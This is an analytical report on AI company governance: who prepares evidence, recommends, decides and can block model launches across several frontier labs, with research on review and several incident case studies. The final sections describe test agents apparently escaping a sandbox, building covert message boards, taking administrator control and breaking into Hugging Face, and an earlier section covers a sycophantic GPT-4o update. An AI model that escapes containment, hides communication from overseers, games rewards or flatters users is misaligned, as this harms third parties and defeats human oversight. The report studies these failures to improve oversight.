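The Frontier Governance Framework gives responsibilities to different bodies because laws impose duties on legal entities, and an advisory group is not a legal entity. OpenAI makes its American operating company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code of practice. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

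OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides about deployment, and under that framework the chief executive decides. Suppose the chief executive approves Model M but the Irish directors think it is too dangerous for Europe. As directors of the company that legally supplies the model, they may well have the power to refuse. But neither framework contains a procedure for refusing, and the advisory group sends its recommendation to leadership, not to the Irish directors. The Irish board could turn out to be another forum without real power, which was Mueller's complaint about ICANN.

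The newer framework handles amendments better. The advisory group, the general counsel and several other named officers may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

It also contains a rule that might have helped with the launch of Model M. When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it records its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For Model M, one condition could have been that a longer test produces a score of five. The tester's result would then have met a recorded condition, and the launch executive would have had to decide whether to suspend the approval. The rule works only if the people running late tests know the conditions.

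### Three stages at OpenAI

The clearest decision point in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is external release. OpenAI has since added others. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What happens | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train, test and use the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, with no live internet access during frontier training | Containment and monitoring |
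| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work | Increasingly, the model's own alignment and controls built into the system, along with monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI get access | As for internal deployment |

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same post, employees at the second stage can give the model access to more of the internet, to the company's chat system and code, and to internal infrastructure. OpenAI watches for dangers such as the model getting round security restrictions and sending confidential data to places it shouldn't. Model M's company also had a separate decision at this stage, made by its head of research.

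The value of the stages depends on who conducts the reviews. In the post, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews the reports on every deployment within the framework's scope. "May" could mean that some decisions to move a model forward no longer reach the group. It could also be loose wording, or refer to minor internal deployments that the framework never covered. Anyone auditing OpenAI should ask for a list of stage reviews and check which of them the group saw.

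The rules for training are less settled. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules.

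OpenAI has also built a system called the Control Room, which, according to IT之家, can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build a shutdown mechanism. Besides such a mechanism, a blocking right needs a rule about who may give the stop instruction without asking anyone, and who may let the work resume.

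### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its rules in 2026. Under the earlier version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, staff write a report on whether a new model has reached a capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company carries out the policy, then decide together whether the model needs stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards are adequate.

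They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about the decision before going ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. Staff can report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint is about that officer. Only the board can approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, two required signatures make a small hierarchy, which helps most if the two people judge independently. There are reasons to doubt that they do. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so both signatories came from the group that had built the company. Under the EU's code, the person who monitors risk should preferably not run research. But this version of Anthropic's policy was stricter than OpenAI's framework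 on amendments, because the executives who applied it could not change it without the board.

Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. It is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, in which Anthropic sets out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. It also dropped the commitment to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including one about the loss of these "unilateral commitments to slow or stop".

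A pause commitment settles in advance what the decision owner must do if the safeguards aren't ready. Without it, the decision owner has to weigh the danger against the risk of falling behind, case by case and usually under pressure. Some argue for dropping the commitment because a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to less careful ones. That may be right, but it depends on a judgement about competitors that executives will be tempted to make in their own favour. A similar temptation arises under OpenAI's exception for a rival's launch.

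Anthropic has since shown that it can still slow down. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November 2026 that it had postponed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks. He had raised the security and safety standards that the company must meet before such training, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is good evidence that the chief executive is willing to delay a model, but no evidence that anyone else at Anthropic could have made him do so.

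Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what material the company's reviewers now receive. The part on misaligned models presents an argument based on eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and then lists limitations. It also includes a section on review before internal deployment and Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude, Anthropic's own AI system, may well find errors in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that Anthropic's models can be trusted.

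The same report lists five changes to the policy since the previous Risk Report, including one to governance and review, so the 2025 division of powers may no longer apply in every detail.

Calvin also complains, again as relayed by thezvi, that a separate "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic wrote to supplement its policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could stop its review before internal deployment without violating that framework.

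### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes a committee the decision owner. Under the February 2025 version, a model that has reached a capability threshold can become generally available only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds its safety case adequate. It names three internal councils as examples of bodies that approve the company's response. A September 2025 revision extended the review of safety cases to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

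This is the closest any of the six companies comes to giving a review body the right to block a launch, because the launch has to wait for the body's approval. The word "appropriate" is a weakness because outsiders can't tell which council has to approve which model, though employees may know. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also object that no named person answers for the decision.

Microsoft comes closer to naming a decision-maker. Its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation, with an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. These officers run governance rather than a product line, which fits the separation in the EU's code, but it also means that the people who own the risk don't build the models.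 Microsoft says the process is also subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, which OpenAI's public documents mostly don't describe.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, describes a simpler arrangement. Research and product teams examine the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A "leadership team" then asks for more information, requires more safeguards or approves the release.

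In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI assigns a "risk owner" to each area of danger. This makes clear who should work on each risk, but not who approves a launch when one owner is satisfied and another is not.

The table below summarises the six documents. "Not stated" means that the document identifies nobody.

| Company and document | Who prepares evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Who hears dissent | Who may make exceptions |
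|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Evaluation staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board, by reversing the decision | Staff who handle the policy on raising concerns | Not stated for lowering safeguards; leadership for amendments |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Not stated; internal and outside experts comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two, by withholding approval | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board | Not stated for lowering safeguards; the board for amendments |
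| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Evaluation staff | Not stated | The "appropriate" governance body | The same body | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Not stated | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The same officers | Existing reporting channels, anonymously if the employee wishes | Not stated |
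| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | A leadership team | The same team | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Government agencies, for imminent threats to the public | Not stated |

Companies revise these documents often, so the table is a better guide to how they have divided the powers than to who holds them now. The entry for Anthropic's blocking right is also an inference, because the policy requires the two officers to decide but has no procedure if they disagree.

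In most rows, only the people who can approve a launch can stop it. A safety reviewer who disagrees with the decision owner can complain through a reporting channel, but those channels mostly exist for breaches of the rules, and an executive who hears an objection, disagrees and launches anyway usually hasn't broken any.

### Rules and conduct

That permissiveness limits what anyone can learn by comparing a company's conduct with its framework. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Even if a court accepted the whole allegation, OpenAI might have followed its decision procedure every time, because the procedure allows the chief executive to read the advisory group's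 recommendation and reject it for commercial reasons.

OpenAI would reveal more about its practice by publishing a few figures than by adding another page of rules: how many recommendations the advisory group made in a year, how many leadership rejected, how often leadership decided without the group, and whether the board has ever reversed a decision. The framework requires none of these figures. The counts would need the kind of correction that Aghion and Tirole recommend, since the group might have learned to recommend what leadership wants, but they would help show whether the procedure is decoupled from the real decisions.

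### Independent ratings

Two outside groups have graded the companies' arrangements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2025. Its staff gathered public documents and questionnaire answers from seven companies, not including Microsoft. The material covered 33 indicators in six areas, and a panel of outside experts gave the grades.

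| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C− | C |
| xAI | C− | D |
| Google DeepMind | D | C− |
| Meta | D− | D |

The governance grade mostly measures a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic's high grade therefore reflects features such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it predates the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy. xAI's grade equals OpenAI's and is well above Google DeepMind's, although xAI's framework does not specify who approves a launch and Google DeepMind's requires approval from a governance body. The grade is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a reviewer can stop a model.

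*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, including criteria on governance. The scores range from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what some competitor already does.

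Campos and Papadatos had already published a model of what a framework should contain, and a company with a different but reasonable approach would lose marks for not matching their model. The raters could also grade only what the companies had written, so OpenAI's score would have been the same even if its leadership had rejected every recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group without announcing it.

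## Interviews, surveys and experiments on review

Published frameworks don't show how often executives take their reviewers' advice, so researchers have interviewed reviewers, surveyed experts and run a few experiments. Most interviews were with people who check products for unfairness, privacy problems and similar harms rather than dangerous capabilities, so only some of what they describe applies to Model M's safety review group.

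### Interviews with ethics reviewers

An early study by Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) looked at "ethics owners", the employees technology companies had put in charge of ethics. As Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the 2019 study found that three common industry beliefs worked against these employees: roughly, that technology can solve most problems, that talent decides who rises, and that the market should decide what gets built.

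Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Responsible AI is a broad label for efforts to make AI fair, transparent and accountable. Fourteen interviewees worked on it alone, and eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. To get people to listen, some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

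Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mainly current and former ethics workers at technology companies. The ethics workers rarely had the authority to change a product, so they relied on persuading their coworkers, who were generally friendly. One avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. For contrast, the researchers also interviewed a director at a large company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team.

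Both samples are small, and neither is random. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The people who agreed may have had worse experiences than most, or the people with the worst experiences may have been unable to talk. Neither study checked the interviewees' accounts against company records of what happened to their recommendations.

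### What gives a reviewer influence

Timing mattered in many of these accounts. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when teams consulted them while still designing a product. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before launch, when a serious objection meant a delay. The tester's result on Model M arrived at a similar point. Early consultation may not fully explain the good experiences, though, because a team that asks for an ethics review at the design stage probably cares more about the answer.

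Reviewers also needed executives to back them. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Reviewers then depended on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations disrupted; one intern had three bosses in three months. Several people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues thought their own seniority was why others listened to their concerns, which suggests that a junior employee with the same concern might have been ignored.

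Company metrics often put reviewers at a disadvantage, because companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, which didn't include the harm a reviewer had prevented. An intern at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged had to look for proof that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more than restricting it would. He never saw evidence that strong, so by default the company left the feature alone.

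Reviewers of dangerous capabilities are better off if their company has set a threshold. On Model M's test, for example, a score of five triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards. When engineers asked one fairness reviewer whether they should aim for 80% or 85%, there was often no clear answer. The safety review group would be in much the same position as the intern when a risk has no threshold, unless company rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to launch.

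Ali and colleagues' interviewees also wanted the authority to require changes before a launch. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several of the 13 discussion groups went further and recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors, a veto that nobody could overrule. Giving so many people a veto would block many safe models. If ten people can each stop a launch, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, together they will block about 65% of safe models, assuming their mistakes are independent. A veto held by one well-informed body is easier to defend. The workshop participants also had a strong interest in responsible AI, and they were describing what they wanted rather than something they had seen work.

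On this evidence, executive support looks the most important of the four, mainly because executives can provide the other three by requiring early review, changing how the company measures success and giving reviewers a blocking right. But an executive's support can disappear when that executive leaves or promises customers a launch date, which is when a written blocking right would be most useful. Neither study compared reviewers who had such a right with reviewers who didn't.

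### Changes since 2023

Companies have since made this work more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts improvised most fairness testing. Studies from 2023 onwards describe routine testing, specialised jobs, oversight boards, and risk thresholds that a product must meet before deployment. Vaast (2025), one of the studies in the review, interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of a change in attitudes than comparing two different groups.

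But more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. In a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues, participants complained that unreasonable deadlines left time only for superficial tests. Interviewees in several studies worried that their reviews were becoming box-ticking exercises, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict.

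Deng and colleagues also found that regulation helps reviewers get support. Staff told their managers that the work was necessary to comply with current or expected laws, and this argument worked best at companies that already had strong legal departments. A reviewer of frontier models in California or the EU can now make the same argument.

Product managers, who often control a launch schedule, have similar problems. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, found that about 80% of its survey respondents had adopted at least one responsible AI practice, despite unclear responsibilities and weak incentives. About 43% had taken training, and 38% had asked about the limitations of the data or the model, both worthwhile steps that don't require delaying a launch.

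Deng and colleagues' counts don't measure how common a problem is across companies, because researchers who interview reviewers are usually looking for obstacles. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that met its inclusion criteria. The larger weakness is in the studies themselves, because 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. They therefore provide much more evidence about how reviewers see their work than about which arrangements change a decision.

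### What experts recommend

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts at leading AI companies, universities and civil society groups whether they agreed with 50 statements about what AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that the companies should assess risk before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict how people use the models, and do red teaming (adversarial testing).

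With 51 respondents, 98% means that all but one agreed. The people who did not respond may have been less enthusiastic, but even if all 41 of them disagreed, about 54% of the 92 people invited would still support each practice. So the experts Schuett and colleagues chose clearly supported these practices, although a different group might have answered differently.

Survey respondents can easily agree that a company should do something when the question doesn't mention the trade-offs. The launch executive could sincerely support third-party audits and still give the outside evaluator only two weeks with Model M. Researchers would learn more by asking how long a launch should wait for an unfinished audit, or who should decide when the auditor and the company disagree.

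Experts and the public may also have different priorities. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues that compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans. The public generally gave higher priority to transparency, accountability and privacy than practitioners did. So agreement among experts can't settle, for example, how much of the safety review group's advice a company should publish, since that depends partly on what the public wants to know.

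Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% reported making recommendations that nobody had implemented. An auditor who had made fifty recommendations and seen one ignored would be included in the 80%, so the share of recommendations that companies rejected would be more informative.

### A grant programme that required review

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which examines proposals for AI research. Applicants to a large grant programme had to write a statement about their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. After the programme had chosen the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two academics read each statement, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They could pass the proposal or send it back with questions, and the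 programme released no money until the review was complete.

The programme kept the final decision, so the review was advisory, but nobody could skip it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks that protection.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, and three of those ten went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41. After the panel asked whether schools might use an AI tutor to replace teachers, the team designing the tutor promised to build it assuming a teacher would be in the room.

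Some of the promises were weaker. Another team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The panel asked for specific design features to reduce that risk. The team replied with plans to protect its own research data, and eventually promised to explain the technology's privacy features in every paper it published. The panel thought this was enough given the level of risk, but an employer who buys the finished product may never read those papers.

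Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects and got answers from 23 projects. All the respondents were willing to go through Stanford's Ethics and Society Review again, and 58% thought it had influenced their project's design. The second figure is very imprecise because so few people answered, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a specific change. One of them was considering making privacy the main research question. Another interviewee said the panel's comments were about data the team had already collected, so it was too late to act on them.

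People may exaggerate a review's influence out of politeness, and a few applied to the programme because it included the review. The survey had no comparison group. It also left out the six large projects, all of which the panel had sent back, so it may have missed some of the biggest effects.

The panel's written comments are better evidence than participants' opinions of it. For 26 of the 35 small proposals, including 18 of the 25 that the panel passed straight away, its members raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned. This suggests that people outside a project can notice things its own team has missed, though the count doesn't show how serious the risks were.

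The prospect of review also changed how some people prepared. An engineering researcher recalled that the team spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology, to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel. Other applicants listed risks and then argued that they were unlikely. In response, the organisers required each team to describe what it would do about the risks. Developers who write safety cases are likely to be tempted to dismiss risks in the same way.

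The panel rejected no proposals, which could mean that it fixed every serious problem or that it would have accepted almost any reply. The 16 proposals it sent back are more informative. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) reports that the review had been required for the institute's grants for five years.

Research proposals are much easier to change than a finished model with a launch date and customers waiting, so the Stanford review is more like a review before training than one before public release. Its most transferable feature is that it controlled something the researchers needed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could similarly make permission to hire staff depend on review. An AI company could also withhold computing time for the next training run until the team has answered the reviewers' questions, which would involve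 the reviewers while the team can still change its plans.

Academic conferences also do ethics reviews, but only after researchers submit a finished paper. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), the AI conference NeurIPS set ethical conditions for accepting several papers in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds. Reviewers can request changes to the paper or reject it, but they can't change how the researchers did the work.

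### Two committees, the same papers

An influential review is only as good as the reviewers' judgement, and NeurIPS has run two large tests of how consistent its reviewers are. In 2014 the organisers divided the reviewers at random into two committees and had both judge the same 170 of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) explains that they accepted a paper if either committee wanted to accept it. This rule made the experiment a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense.

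The conference repeated the test on a larger scale in 2021, again with about 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. It estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review, which is consistent with the 2014 result.

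Those figures seem hard to reconcile until you work through an example. Suppose each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers:

| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 12 | 12 |
| Committee A rejects | 12 | 64 |

The committees disagree about only 24 papers, but each rejects half of the papers the other accepts. They still agree more often than they would by chance. If each had picked 24 papers at random, they would have had only about six in common and disagreed about 36.

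Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. Safety reviews normally approve most of the models they see, so the same reasoning suggests that their approvals would look fairly consistent, but which few models they blocked would depend heavily on who reviewed them. A team whose model has failed might therefore reasonably ask for a second opinion. But if the company grants second opinions only after refusals, the process becomes a polyarchy, in which a model needs approval from only one of the two reviews.

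The size of the disagreement probably doesn't carry over to AI releases. Reviewers of research papers have to judge how interesting and original the work is, which may have no right answer, whereas there is a right answer to whether Model M can break into five networks. Judging whether the residual risk is acceptable is more like judging a paper, so it's reasonable to expect more disagreement about that.

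Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, since their errors can have the same cause. Even so, an AI company could copy the NeurIPS design with fairly little effort by giving the same launch documents to two groups that don't talk to each other until both have written their conclusions. If one group would approve Model M and the other would not, the launch executive would learn of a disagreement that a single agreed recommendation would hide.

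### Being accountable to someone

Companies often try to improve people's judgement by making them explain it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on this and finds that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and judges how people reached a decision rather than how it turned out.

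The benefits shrink when these conditions are missing. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed to a position tend to look for ways to defend it.

*Do the Right Thing* reports a similar result from an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015), a later review, links accountability to other problems in particular studies, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

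These findings apply to Model M. If the launch executive has already announced a date, the safety review group knows which answer the executive wants. The pressure is worse if the executive also decides who stays in the group, as OpenAI's leadership does. Executives could ask for the group's written opinion before giving their own. They could also tell reviewers at the start that someone will later examine their reasoning. Reviewers who learn this after reaching a view may only defend that view better.

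Much of this research comes from laboratories, where participants make quick decisions that won't affect their careers. A safety reviewer may spend months on a model and know the people who built it. That familiarity could increase the pressure to give an acceptable answer, or it could make the reviewer confident enough to disagree. The experiments are therefore more useful for identifying which conditions deserve attention than for estimating how large their effects would be at an AI company.

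### Double-checking in hospitals

Medicine has studied second checks for much longer than AI companies have. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify the patient and the drug before giving certain high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, or one fewer error per about 1,160 medications. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

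If the second nurse had worked independently and caught 70% of the remaining errors, like the hypothetical reviewers of Model M, the rate would have fallen to about 0.9. It actually fell by 29%. The nurses may have made the same mistakes, or each may have taken less care because of the other, as in the models of reduced effort.

Later research has not settled whether double-checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparisons in that review didn't define independent checking or establish whether nurses were doing it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reports that a review by Koyama and colleagues found that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. But it suggests that unclear definitions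 and poor reporting of whether nurses followed the procedure may explain the result. We can't learn much from such studies about what a proper independent check would achieve.

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* calls a check "primed" when the second nurse already knows the answer and confirms it. The paperwork can look the same for both kinds of check. Nurses also skip checks because they are busy, no colleague is free, people keep interrupting them, or the risk seems low.

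One simulation suggests how far practice can depart from procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave drugs in a room that contained deliberate errors and hazards. They typically spotted or avoided six of the eight but completed only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Nearly half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other steps. The staff knew it was an exercise, so they may have behaved differently from usual.

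The error rates don't apply to AI, where companies have far fewer launches to learn from than nurses have doses. But a safety review can easily become a primed check, as it did when the outside evaluator accepted Model M's score of five without checking it. Two signatures on the launch form would not have revealed this. The company could instead give the second reviewer the raw test logs and withhold the first reviewer's conclusion until the second reviewer has recorded a score.

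## AI releases and incidents that tested internal review

Interviews and experiments rarely trace a real warning through a company to the person who decides what to do about it. A few AI releases and incidents have left enough of a public record to try tracing one. For each, it helps to ask who had the warning, who could object, who decided, what the rules required and who answered for the decision afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, with some from journalists and a little from outsiders who had access to company files.

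### A Bing test in India

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major models before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo had heard this from others. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, then did nothing to stop a wider release.

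Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that some users had received results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The claim that the board did nothing afterwards, however, still depends on Kokotajlo's second-hand account.

Formally, the joint board had more power than most reviewers in today's company frameworks, because a model needed its approval. But Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could start running the model without asking. The board seems to have had nothing it could withhold, unlike Stanford's ethics panel, which could hold back a research grant until it was satisfied.

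Users in India had the earliest warning of problems with Microsoft's new Bing, and it was accurate. Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023 and within two weeks had to limit the length of conversations, because long ones produced hostile and bizarre replies.

Hardly anyone was held accountable for the missed approval at the time. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an OpenAI director learned of it from an employee in a corridor, after a long board meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't mentioned it. The directors could have imposed consequences, but they had to know about the breach first.

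### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company later acknowledged that this behavior carried risks to users' mental health.

Nearly all the evidence about this decision comes from OpenAI, but its May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is unusually frank. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no predeployment test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so nobody could express that unease as a score. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the test and trial results and launched the model, which it later called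 the wrong decision.

Unlike the late result on Model M, the testers' warning reached the people who decided, but they gave more weight to evidence that looked stronger. Part of that evidence was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also measured how users responded. If people enjoy flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it, which is a common-cause error.

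No rule required anyone to stop the launch. OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework ten days earlier, but it covers only abilities that could cause catastrophic harm. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block launches over qualitative signals even when the measurements look good. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteer users.

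These changes make testers' impressions a formal part of the launch decision. They don't specify how many testers must have concerns to block a launch, or who must explain a launch that goes ahead over their objections. An executive could still launch a model that scored well and pleased users, even if three experts were worried about it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which carried out long series of actions without a person approving each one. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers. An internal research model did most of this. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards.

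OpenAI's account of the preceding weeks is in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which it published on August 26.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No shutdown |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
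| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's losses | Recognised OpenAI's involvement, told Hugging Face and began containment |

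OpenAI took 55 days from the first of these observations to recognize that its agents had probably attacked another company. The intrusion took place between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

Responders had identified the agents' message board by June 27. Yet according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not know that it existed, or did not appreciate what communication between agents meant. They treated the damaged service as the problem and repaired it. When the tests resumed, agents soon built another message board by a different method. As with Model M, one part of the company had information that would have changed how another part understood its task.

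How people classified the incident probably made this worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team that finds a vulnerability will naturally fix it and restart the service, whereas an alignment researcher might have asked why so many agents were looking for vulnerabilities and whether they would look for another.

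The delay also affected training. The research model trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found some agents had been rewarded after getting round their restrictions, which can reinforce the behaviour. A prompt stop in May might therefore have prevented some of this training as well as protecting the network.

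Stopping the tests in June might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents later used a different, previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI might have restarted the tests without understanding the first flaw. But the advice on June 27 to continue and the restart on July 7 were decisions that individuals could own, and OpenAI didn't identify who was responsible for either in its account of those days.

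### What the rules covered

A review before release would have come too late to prevent this damage, because the test caused it before any launch decision was due. OpenAI runs such tests to find out what a model can do, so that reviewers can decide which safeguards it needs.

A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but it is unclear whether this test counted as large-scale. A small number of employees used the research model, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. Measuring scale by the number of staff would miss most of that activity.

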